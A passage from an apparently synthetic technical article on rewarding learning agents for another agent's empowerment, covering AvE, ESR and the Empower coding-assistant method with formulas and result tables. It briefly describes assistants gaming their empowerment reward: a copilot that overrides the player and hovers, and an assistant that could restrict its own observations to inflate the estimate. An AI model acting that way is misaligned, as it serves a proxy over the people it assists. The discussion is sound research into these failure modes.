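# Rewarding learning agents for preserving or expanding other agents' options

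## Basic ideas: multi-agent learning, auxiliary rewards and empowerment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer assigns a number to each step as the reward, such as a point for reaching a destination or a deduction for a collision. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several agents in the same environment, so the designer can also make one agent's reward depend on another agent's situation. A warehouse robot could earn a bonus when the people around it can get to more places, or receive a penalty when it blocks their way.

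Researchers have designed such rewards in several ways. Some measure how much control the other agent has over what happens next, and some count the states it can reach. Others measure how much the learner influences the other agent's behaviour, or penalise the learner for removing the other agent's options. These measures often give similar results in simple environments but differ elsewhere, and most do not depend on what the other agent wants.

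### Several learners in one environment

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) called this view solipsistic because a second agent can only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman proposed using the Markov game, or stochastic game, instead, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces back to Shapley in 1953.

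A Markov game has n agents, and each agent i has its own set of actions. At every step all of them act at once. Their joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and the state s together determine the probabilities of the next state, and agent i then receives its own reward rᵢ(a, s). Each agent follows a policy πᵢ, which assigns a probability to every action it might take in a given situation. In the notation of *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), agent i tries to maximise

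Rᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(aₜ, sₜ) ],

where E is the average over chance and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everyone's policy appears on the left-hand side. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses, this is where the trouble starts: there is one value per agent, each depends on what all the others do, and no single number remains to optimise.

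The game is a team problem if every agent has the same reward, while agents with unrelated rewards each pursue only their own. Rewarding an agent for another agent's options falls between these cases, since the agents' rewards remain separate but one of them includes a term that depends on what another agent can do.

### Adding a term about another agent

Call the learner that receives the extra term the acting agent, and the agent whose options or behaviour the term measures the affected agent. The acting agent's reward then has the form

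r = r_task + λ · r_aux.

The task reward r_task is for the acting agent's own task. The auxiliary reward r_aux depends on the affected agent, and the weight λ sets how much task reward the acting agent will give up to increase r_aux. When λ = 0, the acting agent is an ordinary learner. A penalty has the same form, but the auxiliary term is subtracted. A bystander is anyone the acting agent affects whose situation is not included in the formula.

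In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used this form to train assistants for people. The task reward covered general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the auxiliary reward was an estimate of the person's control over the environment.

If a designer knows a person's reward function, the direct solution is to reward the assistant for what the person wants. Usually nobody knows it, so the assistant must infer it from the person's behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists reasons this inference can go wrong: people pursue their goals imperfectly, do not always know what those goals are, and change their minds. An assistant that optimises a slightly wrong guess can do harm.

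Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that tries to guess the person's goal wrongly guesses B and opens that door. A robot that scores the person's options opens both B and C. Opening A or D would add no options, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. This second robot needs to know where the doors lead and which ones the person fits through, but not where the person is going.

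Du and colleagues found that inferring the goal worked better than using a goal-free term when the list of candidate goals was short and contained the right one. This seems unsurprising, since good information about a goal is worth using. The case for a goal-free term therefore depends on how often that information is poor.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

To include "control" in a reward, a designer must quantify it. The most common measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The definitions below come from *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013).

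Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome X is before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the amount that knowing X tells an observer about Y:

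I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Now suppose that a sender picks a signal x and a receiver gets y with probability p(y|x). The rule p(y|x) is the channel. How much information gets through depends on the channel and also on how the sender uses it, since a sender who always transmits the same signal conveys nothing over even a perfect line. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing signals:

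C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Capacity is therefore a property of the channel alone.

### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied capacity to an agent acting in a world. They wanted a general measure of how good a situation is, one that a designer would not have to rewrite for every task. They were partly inspired by the board game Othello, where strong players value mobility, the number of moves open to them. In *Empowerment*, also from 2005, they explain that counting moves is not enough because different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions.

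Their solution was to treat the agent's actions as the signal sent and its sensor reading some steps later as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

𝔈(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s).

Here s is the starting state, A₁ to Aₙ are the next n actions and Sₙ is what the agent's sensors register after them. In this original form, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not react along the way. If an agent has a hundred different actions but they all lead to the same perceived result, its empowerment is zero.

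In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one result, so knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the outcome and H(Sₙ|A) is zero. Empowerment is then the largest possible entropy of the outcome, which the agent gets by making every reachable state equally likely. This equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an agent that can reach four cells has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and doubling the number of cells adds one bit.

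Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions or stay put. After one step it can be in 5 cells (2.32 bits), and after five steps in 61 (5.93 bits). They then placed a box on the grid. If the box cannot move, it blocks some of the agent's paths, and empowerment near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to up to 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome.

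That gain disappears if the agent's sensors do not register the box, and empowerment goes back to 5.93 bits everywhere. Its value therefore depends on what the state includes, so a designer who wants to reward somebody else's empowerment has to decide which features of the world count as outcomes for that person. If the position of every movable object counts, for example, a cluttered room scores well.

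The number of steps is another such choice. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticises it as arbitrary and constructs cases in which two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. The measure doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the end point. As a possible fix, the paper suggests measuring capacity from actions to whole trajectories.

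### A noisy example

Most interesting worlds involve chance, and in those worlds counting states no longer gives the right answer. Suppose a person has two buttons, one meant to turn a light on and the other to turn it off. Each button works as intended with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

Whichever button the person presses, some doubt about the result remains. Its size is the entropy of a 90/10 split:

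H(S′|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The entropy of the result itself is largest, at 1 bit, when the person presses both buttons equally often. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Both outcomes are still reachable, yet a one-in-ten failure rate has removed almost half of the control. (With two buttons the symmetry gives away the best distribution. In general the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds it: start with all actions equally likely, raise the probability of those whose results stand out most from the average result, and repeat until the values settle.)

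Suppose now that the person in fact presses the first button 90% of the time. The light comes on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the entropy of an 82/18 split is 0.68 bits. The mutual information between what the person does and what happens is

I(A;S′) = 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits.

The buttons work exactly as before. Only the person's habits differ from the distribution that attains the maximum.

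The 0.21 bits is the person's effective empowerment, which is the same mutual information computed for the policy the agent actually follows, without the maximisation. The name comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls much the same quantity "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it can never exceed empowerment proper. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, credit the distinction to Capdepuy, who used the terms "actualized" and "potential" empowerment. In their example, a hiker on a peak with trails leading down on every side has high potential empowerment, and produces effective empowerment by walking down one trail today and a different one tomorrow.

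There is a practical reason to settle for the effective version. A learning system has records of what people do, and it has no records of what they would do under the best possible distribution of actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* accordingly defines its objective as

𝓔(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ],

where π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, aₜ is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly drawn later moment.

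The substitution has a drawback, though. Someone who wants the light on has good reason to press the first button every time, which makes their effective empowerment zero. If they pressed the buttons at random instead, it would rise to 0.53 bits. An acting agent with effective empowerment in its reward can therefore gain either by improving what the affected agent's actions can do or by making that agent's behaviour more varied, and only the first clearly helps the affected agent.

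### Four different questions

Klyubin and colleagues had an agent's own empowerment in mind. Turning the measure towards someone else takes one more step, because the acting agent's behaviour is now part of the affected agent's channel. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write this out for a human h and a robot r:

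p(s′ | s, a_h) = Σ π_r(a_r | s) · P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r), with the sum over the robot's actions a_r.

The formula averages over the robot's choices when calculating the results of the human's actions. An unpredictable robot reduces the human's control by adding noise to those results, and an obstructive one does so by making different human actions lead to the same state.

Having a large effect on another agent is different from increasing its empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) distinguish an egoistic agent, which maximises its own empowerment, from an altruistic one, which maximises another agent's, and they point out that the altruistic agent is not maximising its power over the other. Influence rewards, by contrast, do encourage an agent to have a large effect on another. The main families of auxiliary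 reward correspond to the following questions.

| Question | Auxiliary reward | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| What can the affected agent control? | Empowerment or effective empowerment | The results of its different actions |
| What can it reach? | Number or variety of its future states | Nothing; it counts or spreads over states |
| What can the acting agent change about it? | Social influence reward | Its action probabilities after what the acting agent did, and their average over what the acting agent might have done |
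| What has it lost because of the acting agent? | Penalty for disempowerment or for other lost options | Its options now, and its options under a reference policy such as the acting agent doing nothing |

A person's empowerment can fall even when the number of states they can reach stays the same. For example, a person in a room with a single exit to a corridor can either stay or try to leave. While a robot keeps clear of the exit, the person can reach two places and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot moves in and out of the doorway at random, so that an attempt to leave succeeds half the time, the person can still reach both places, but their empowerment is only 0.32 bits, which is 0.68 bits less than when the robot keeps clear. If the robot stays in the doorway permanently, the person can reach only one place and loses the full bit of empowerment.

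The robot's influence depends on how the person reacts. Someone absorbed in a book stays in the chair whether or not the robot blocks the exit, so the robot has zero influence on that person's actions even when it takes away the only way out. If a restless person gets up whenever the exit is clear and sits down whenever it is blocked, the robot can gain a great deal of influence by moving back and forth.

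Finally, suppose somebody locked the door an hour before the robot arrived. The person controls nothing and can reach only one place, but the robot did not cause this, since the door would have stayed locked if the robot had done nothing. A reward for the person's empowerment gives the robot a reason to fetch the key, but a penalty for options lost because of the robot does not.

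## Rewarding an agent for another agent's empowerment

A robot that might fetch a key for a locked-in person needs a figure for that person's empowerment at every step of its training. Du and colleagues supply one in Assistance via Empowerment (AvE) and add it to an ordinary reward:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · 𝔈_human(s_h).

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human, R_original is the task reward, c_emp is the same weight as λ, and 𝔈_human is the assistant's estimate of the human's empowerment in state s_h. The human has a goal and a possibly poor policy for reaching it, but neither appears in the formula. The assistant treats the human's actions as part of the environment's dynamics, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can use standard reinforcement learning.

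### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues first tried this on a grid with a simulated human and several blocks. The human heads straight for a goal cell and cannot move the blocks. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent free cell, and it sees the human and the blocks but not the goal. To estimate the human's empowerment, the assistant assumes the human can step into any adjacent free cell, samples 1,000 trajectories, and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of human and blocks.

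The comparison assistant infers the human's goal by keeping a probability for each candidate goal and updating these probabilities after every human move. In one scenario, two blocks trap the human in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround the human at the centre of the grid. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the human had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

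| Assistant | Human in corner: success, mean steps | Human in centre: success, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| AvE's cheaper proxy for empowerment | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
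| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so the figure of 2.27 steps in the third row covers only the half of the trials that succeeded.

When the list of goals was short and correct, the human got from the centre to the goal in about half as many steps with the inference assistant as with the empowerment assistant. When the list was wrong or included every cell, about half of the inference assistant's centre trials failed. An assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal sometimes put a block on it, and the human then walked up to the block and waited. The assistant learned about the goal only from the human's actions, so it got no further evidence and never corrected the mistake. The empowerment assistant doesn't use a list of goals, and it has a reason to clear a block from the human's path whatever is underneath.

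Some of this advantage depends on how passive the simulated human is. A real person would probably point at the block or complain, and an assistant that could use such signals would escape the loop. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that moment would free the goal, and they propose hybrids of the two methods as future work.

### A copilot for Lunar Lander

Du and colleagues ran their second test with real people playing the video game Lunar Lander. The player steers a falling craft with a main thruster and two side thrusters and tries to land it between two flags, which most people find very difficult. The researchers trained a copilot that receives the player's input and keeps it unless the input's estimated value is below the best action's by more than a set margin. The copilot sees the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags.

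However, the copilot's task reward did depend on landing at the flags, so even without an empowerment term it had an incentive to work out the target from the player's inputs. The experiment can therefore show whether an empowerment bonus helps when added to that reward, but not whether the bonus can replace information about the goal.

Du and colleagues first tested simulated pilots, each an impaired version of a good pilot that landed 58.2% of the time on its own. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. The corresponding figures were 0, 2.8 and 10.8% for a pilot that only steered sideways, and 0, 5.9 and 9.7% for one that did nothing. The bonus made no real difference to a laggy pilot, which repeated its previous action 85% of the time and landed in 37.3% of games with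 the bonus and 38.4% without it.

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part in the user study. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with one copilot and then 50 with the other, without knowing how the two differed. The order varied between participants. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the laggy pilot, and they kept learning as the person played. People landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot (standard deviation 9) and 33% with the empowerment copilot (standard deviation 7; p < 0.0001 for the difference).

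The empowerment copilot, which was meant to increase people's control, doubled their success rate, but the survey results were less clear. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55), and this was the only difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of questions. Agreement that they had enough control over the craft rose from 3.6 to 4.7, but this was not significant after the correction (p = 0.175).

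The player and the copilot steer the same craft, so the bonus measures what can happen to the craft, whoever is steering. Participants commented that the empowerment copilot kept the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters, a tradeoff most of them could work with. When Du and colleagues raised c_emp too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere. Landing, the player's goal, removes the options that the bonus rewards, so only the task reward makes landing worthwhile.

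### What each estimator has to know

AvE's two experiments used different estimates of empowerment because the one that suits a small grid does not work for a spacecraft. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the exact value for a given state as follows.

1. List every sequence a of n actions that the affected agent could take, and work out the probability p(s′|a) of each end state.
2. Give all sequences the same probability.
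3. For each sequence, measure how far its results differ from the average result: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], where p(s′) averages over the sequences with their current probabilities.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. The average of d(a) is the current estimate in bits, and Salge and colleagues stop when it changes by less than a chosen threshold.

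For example, a person might face three open doors, where B leads to one room and C and D both lead to another. If the person chooses each door with equal probability, they enter the second room two times out of three. This gives d = log₂ 3 = 1.58 for B and d = log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 for C and D, so the first estimate is 0.92 bits. The update multiplies the probability of B by 3 and the others by 1.5, which after rescaling gives ½, ¼ and ¼. Every d now equals 1, so the algorithm stops at 1 bit, the same empowerment the person would have without door D.

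The method needs the full table of transition probabilities. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the result is exact for a fixed horizon, but it must be computed separately for each state, and each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) computed three-step empowerment in a small taxi game with 500 states and six actions, which means 216 sequences per state. Ten steps would mean about 60 million per state.

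The taxi game also shows why empowerment can be worth computing. Empowerment was high at the centre of the map, where the taxi can go in any direction. It also rose where a passenger was waiting, because the pick-up action has an effect there, even though Jung and colleagues had not programmed the algorithm to treat passengers as important.

Another problem with such tables is that the assistant's own behaviour is part of the human's channel, so the table in step 1 changes whenever training changes the assistant's policy.

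If actions have deterministic results, the algorithm is unnecessary because counting the distinct end states is enough. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) introduced a sampling method for this case, which simulates some of the action sequences and counts the distinct states they end in. AvE's gridworld assistant did much the same. Counting requires a simulator that can start from the current state, but it doesn't require probabilities.

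The estimate has two weaknesses. A sample of 1,000 trajectories contains at most 1,000 end states, so the estimate never exceeds about 10 bits. More seriously, it counts chance outcomes as options. It gives 1 bit instead of 0.53 for the unreliable light switch in the earlier example.

In a continuous world, no two simulated trajectories end in exactly the same place, so the number of distinct end states always equals the sample size. To avoid this, Jung and colleagues added a little noise to the dynamics, so that results very close together no longer counted as distinct, and approximated the resulting integrals with random samples. They also learned the dynamics from experience instead of assuming them. Du and colleagues judged this kind of calculation and several later methods, including a water-filling algorithm, too slow for training with a person at the controls.

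Their much simpler proxy is the variance of the final states of a few random trajectories from the current state (10 per state in Lunar Lander), with each final state written as a list of numbers. The assistant uses this variance in place of 𝔈_human. On a simulated pendulum, where the true empowerment values are known, the proxy was highest in the upright position, as empowerment is.

Variance and empowerment can still rank situations very differently. Suppose that half of a person's actions take them to one end of a 10-metre corridor and half to the other end. The variance of their final position is 25 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they can instead stop reliably at any of ten points a metre apart, the variance falls to 8.25 while empowerment rises to 3.3 bits. An assistant trained on the variance proxy would prefer the first arrangement. A gust of wind that blows the person about would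 also raise its reward, since variance does not separate the effects of actions from the effects of chance. Du and colleagues explicitly assume that noise is weak and equally strong in every state. In the gridworld, the proxy reduced success only slightly but added up to 3.55 steps, and it occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

### A lower bound from guessing the action

It is also possible to estimate empowerment without a simulator or a table, by asking how well an observer could guess the actions from their result. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the fact that mutual information is symmetric:

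I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s).

The second term is the doubt about the actions that remains after seeing where they led. Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each action given the result, which nobody has. Mohamed and Rezende replaced it with a neural network's guess q(a|s′,s), called the decoder. A wrong guess can only increase the apparent doubt, so

I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A|s) + E[log q(A|S′,s)].

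In the light switch example, H(A) is 1 bit if the person presses both buttons equally often. A decoder that assigns the first button a probability of 0.9 when the light is on is exactly right, and the bound equals the true 0.53 bits. An overconfident decoder that assigns it 0.99 gives a bound of only 0.32 bits, and one that always assigns each button 0.5 gives a bound of zero.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from recorded triples of starting state, actions and end state. Then a second network, the source, shifts probability towards action sequences that the decoder can identify from their results, while a limit on its entropy stops its distribution from spreading without end. A further network output learns to estimate empowerment directly from the state, so using the estimate as a reward takes little computation. Mohamed and Rezende report that the resulting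 behaviour matched the behaviour produced by computing empowerment exactly, where that was feasible.

A robot guided by such an estimate must learn three distributions at once, which *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) lists as the decoder, the source and the policy that actually controls the system. The source is hard to learn when the robot is assisting a person, because finding the maximum requires someone to carry out actions in the proportions the source specifies. A robot can do this with its own motors, but it can't reasonably ask the person to do it. The estimate can also rise because the decoder has improved in some part of the environment, even if what the person can do there hasn't changed.

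### Learning the reward from what people do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids the search for a maximum by settling for effective empowerment. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), needs only records of the human and the assistant acting together. From these it learns three functions, each of which outputs a list of numbers:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the present, including the robot's action and the human's action.
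- φ′(s, a_R) represents the present without the human's action.
- ψ(g) represents a later state g, drawn at random from what followed.

The training is contrastive. The program takes a batch of recorded moments together with a later state for each, and learns to match every moment to its own later state among all the later states in the batch. It does this once with φ and once with φ′. After enough training, the inner product of two lists approximates a log ratio of probabilities:

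φ(s, a_R, a_H)ᵀψ(g) ≈ log [P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g)] − log C₁,

φ′(s, a_R)ᵀψ(g) ≈ log [P(g | s, a_R) / P(g)] − log C₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(g). What remains, apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is best, is how much more likely the later state became because of the human's action. The assistant's reward is this difference:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R))ᵀψ(g).

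The reward's average is the mutual information between the human's action and the future. For the person who uses both light buttons equally, pressing the first one and getting light gives a reward of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. Pressing it and staying in the dark gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The first outcome happens nine times in ten and the second once in ten, so the average is again 0.53 bits.

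Standard reinforcement learning then trains the assistant on r, while the three functions continue to learn from new records. A version that took the most empowering action at each moment, without considering later ones, performed far worse. Leaving the robot's action out of φ and φ′ also worsened results, especially on crowded grids.

The experiments repeated AvE's block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, AvE and ESR ended at about the same level, but AvE reached it sooner. On the more crowded grids, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

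The second benchmark was Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks prepare and pass dishes in an awkwardly laid out kitchen. A program that imitates recorded human play took the place of the human. The table gives the mean reward in three kitchen layouts, with error margins where the paper provides them.

| Layout | ESR | AvE | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
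| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 69.26 |

ESR far outperforms AvE in the Cramped Room, but the random assistant is a more informative baseline. It beat AvE in every layout and reward inference in two of the three, and ESR beat it by 21 to 40%. AvE probably fails here because random simulated trajectories almost never produce a finished dish, so they give little information about which kitchen states are useful, whereas ESR learns from a partner who does finish dishes.

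In the Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. This made the human's action matter more, but it may not have been the quickest way to make the next soup.

No real people took part in these experiments. ESR also has to observe the human's actions, which may be hard outside a game. By contrast, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that the measure Franzmeyer and colleagues test against AvE, a count of the other agent's choices, depends only on that agent's states. ESR also assumes that both parties share one description of the state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that if the assistant can restrict what it observes, it may find ways to raise the estimate without helping anybody.

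### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to large language models (LLMs). An assistant in a code editor proposes the next stretch of a program. The programmer accepts or rejects it, types something, and gets another proposal. Such assistants often start well, then guess wrongly what the programmer wants and leave the programmer with a long block of code to repair.

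Ellis and colleagues reason that text which anybody could have predicted contains no decision. If the assistant writes that text and then stops, the programmer's next keystroke is one that matters. Formally, the effective empowerment of the next token (a word or part of a word) cannot exceed the entropy of that token:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far).

An LLM can estimate the right-hand side from a single example, as minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to what the programmer actually wrote. The training method, called Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and looks for the longest continuation that satisfies

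−log₂ π̂(continuation | text so far) < η,

where π̂ is the LLM's probability for the whole continuation. In other words, the continuation must have a likelihood above 2^(−η). The assistant then learns to produce exactly this continuation and stop.

The simulations use η = 0.32, which sets the threshold at a likelihood of 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, their running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

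The bound shows that predictable text carries little empowerment, but unpredictable text may carry little too. For example, a variable's name is hard to guess but doesn't affect what the program does, and the rule still leaves it to the programmer. Unlike AvE and ESR, the method doesn't reward the assistant during interaction. It uses empowerment to select examples for ordinary supervised training, and η, rather than a weight λ, determines how much the assistant takes over.

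For the simulations, Ellis and colleagues used one LLM as the programmer and another as the assistant. The simulated programmer also wrote the training programs, which were attempts at 4,138 competition problems. The LLM that estimated likelihoods received only the code so far, not the problem. The test set had 554 problems. The baselines were untrained assistants, some with a limit on length, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the final program passed all tests.

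| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though its lead in the fifth was about one standard error. It also came first on a score that gives a correct program less credit the more text the programmer had to read and write. Short suggestions alone do not explain these results. With the Llama programmer, an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens led to fewer correct programs than Empower, even though the programmer accepted more of its suggestions.

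The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The six improvements over training on 20-token continuations average about 107%, and only one of them, for the Llama assistant with the Llama programmer, comes near 192%. In that pairing, the trained baseline did much worse than the untrained assistant (9.7% against 17.0%), so it was easy to beat. No baseline has the simulated programmer working alone, so it is difficult to tell how much any of these assistants helped.

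Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B, Empower and the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens, on one of two Python problems. They worked for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. 78% said they would most enjoy using Empower (p = 0.015), and 61% favoured it on relevance, though the relevance result could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

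| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These people used a looser rule than the one in the simulations. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, which lowers the threshold from 80% to 6.25%. A suggestion of twelve tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, would still pass. The rule therefore allowed more than obvious completions, and participants rejected more than 90% of all suggestions.

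The acceptance rates also don't show that Empower made far fewer suggestions. By these averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from its rival. People seem to have liked that Empower interrupted less and left them less to delete. A comparison with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short and infrequent would have shown whether stopping at decisions in particular matters. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether participants solved more problems with Empower.

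### What the geometry adds

AvE aims at potential empowerment, the maximum, while ESR and Empower use the effective kind. Ji and colleagues clarify what each of these measures, in a theoretical paper about a single agent with no experiments on assistance. They treat the agent's input as a choice of skill, meaning a whole way of behaving that can react to events along the way, and the output as the state at a random later time. Each skill produces a probability distribution over later states. Their first theorem is

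𝔈(s₀) = min over q of max over p of D_KL(p ‖ q),

where p ranges over all the distributions the agent can bring about from s₀ and q over all distributions whatever. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q, just as d(a) did in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Potential empowerment is therefore the radius of the smallest ball that contains everything the agent can bring about, and with the best set of skills each one lies on the ball's surface.

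Both light buttons, for instance, lie 0.53 bits from the fifty-fifty average. For the person who presses the first button 90% of the time, the average moves towards that button, leaving the first 0.04 bits away and the second 1.79 bits away. Effective empowerment weights these distances by how often the person presses each button, which gives 0.21 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* equates its mutual information with the distance to the furthest distribution, but the two are equal only when the mutual information is at its maximum.

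The difference matters for a helper. In one of Ji and colleagues' grids, an agent that seeks potential empowerment picks up a key and then walks to the middle of the area that the key opens up. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives a similar example, in which two agents are in locked rooms and the one with a key is described as having higher effective empowerment even if it never leaves. Under ESR's definition, an option nobody uses adds nothing, so an ESR assistant would gain by bringing a person the key only if the person then sometimes went through the door.

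Ji and colleagues also ask whether empowerment prepares an agent for a goal it does not yet know. Suppose that chance assigns every state an independent reward, with no state favoured, and that the agent then picks its best skill. They prove that its expected reward is at least

I(Z;S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where Z is the skill and S₊ the later state. This gives some support to AvE's premise, at least in worlds with a finite number of states: more empowerment raises the minimum that the expected reward from an unknown goal is sure to reach.

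But a state with a higher minimum can have a lower expected reward. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reach two places reliably with one from which it can reach three places less reliably. The first has more empowerment, but the second has the higher expected reward. If some states are more likely to matter than others, an agent can also have a lot of control over things that never matter.

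In continuous worlds the guarantee no longer holds. An agent may have any number of distinguishable skills whose results all lie within a tiny region, and if reward changes smoothly from place to place, those results are all worth nearly the same. For example, a robot might let a person put down a cup at any of a thousand distinguishable points on one coaster. The person would gain about 10 bits of empowerment but almost nothing useful. AvE's variance proxy would give the coaster a low score because it measures how far apart the results are, so in this case the crude proxy works better than empowerment itself.

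## Rewarding an agent for the number of states another can reach

AvE's gridworld assistant counted the states a person could end up in because, where nothing happens by chance, the logarithm of that count equals empowerment. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques treated the count as an objective in its own right in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2022. They reward an acting agent for giving another agent, which they call the leader, more choice, meaning more variety in the states the leader may be in a little later. The acting agent doesn't know the leader's goal.

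Their hypothesis is that an agent with more choice can get to better states, whatever its task happens to be. For support they draw on the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The acting agent learns a policy that maximises

Σₜ γ_Aᵗ C(sₜ),

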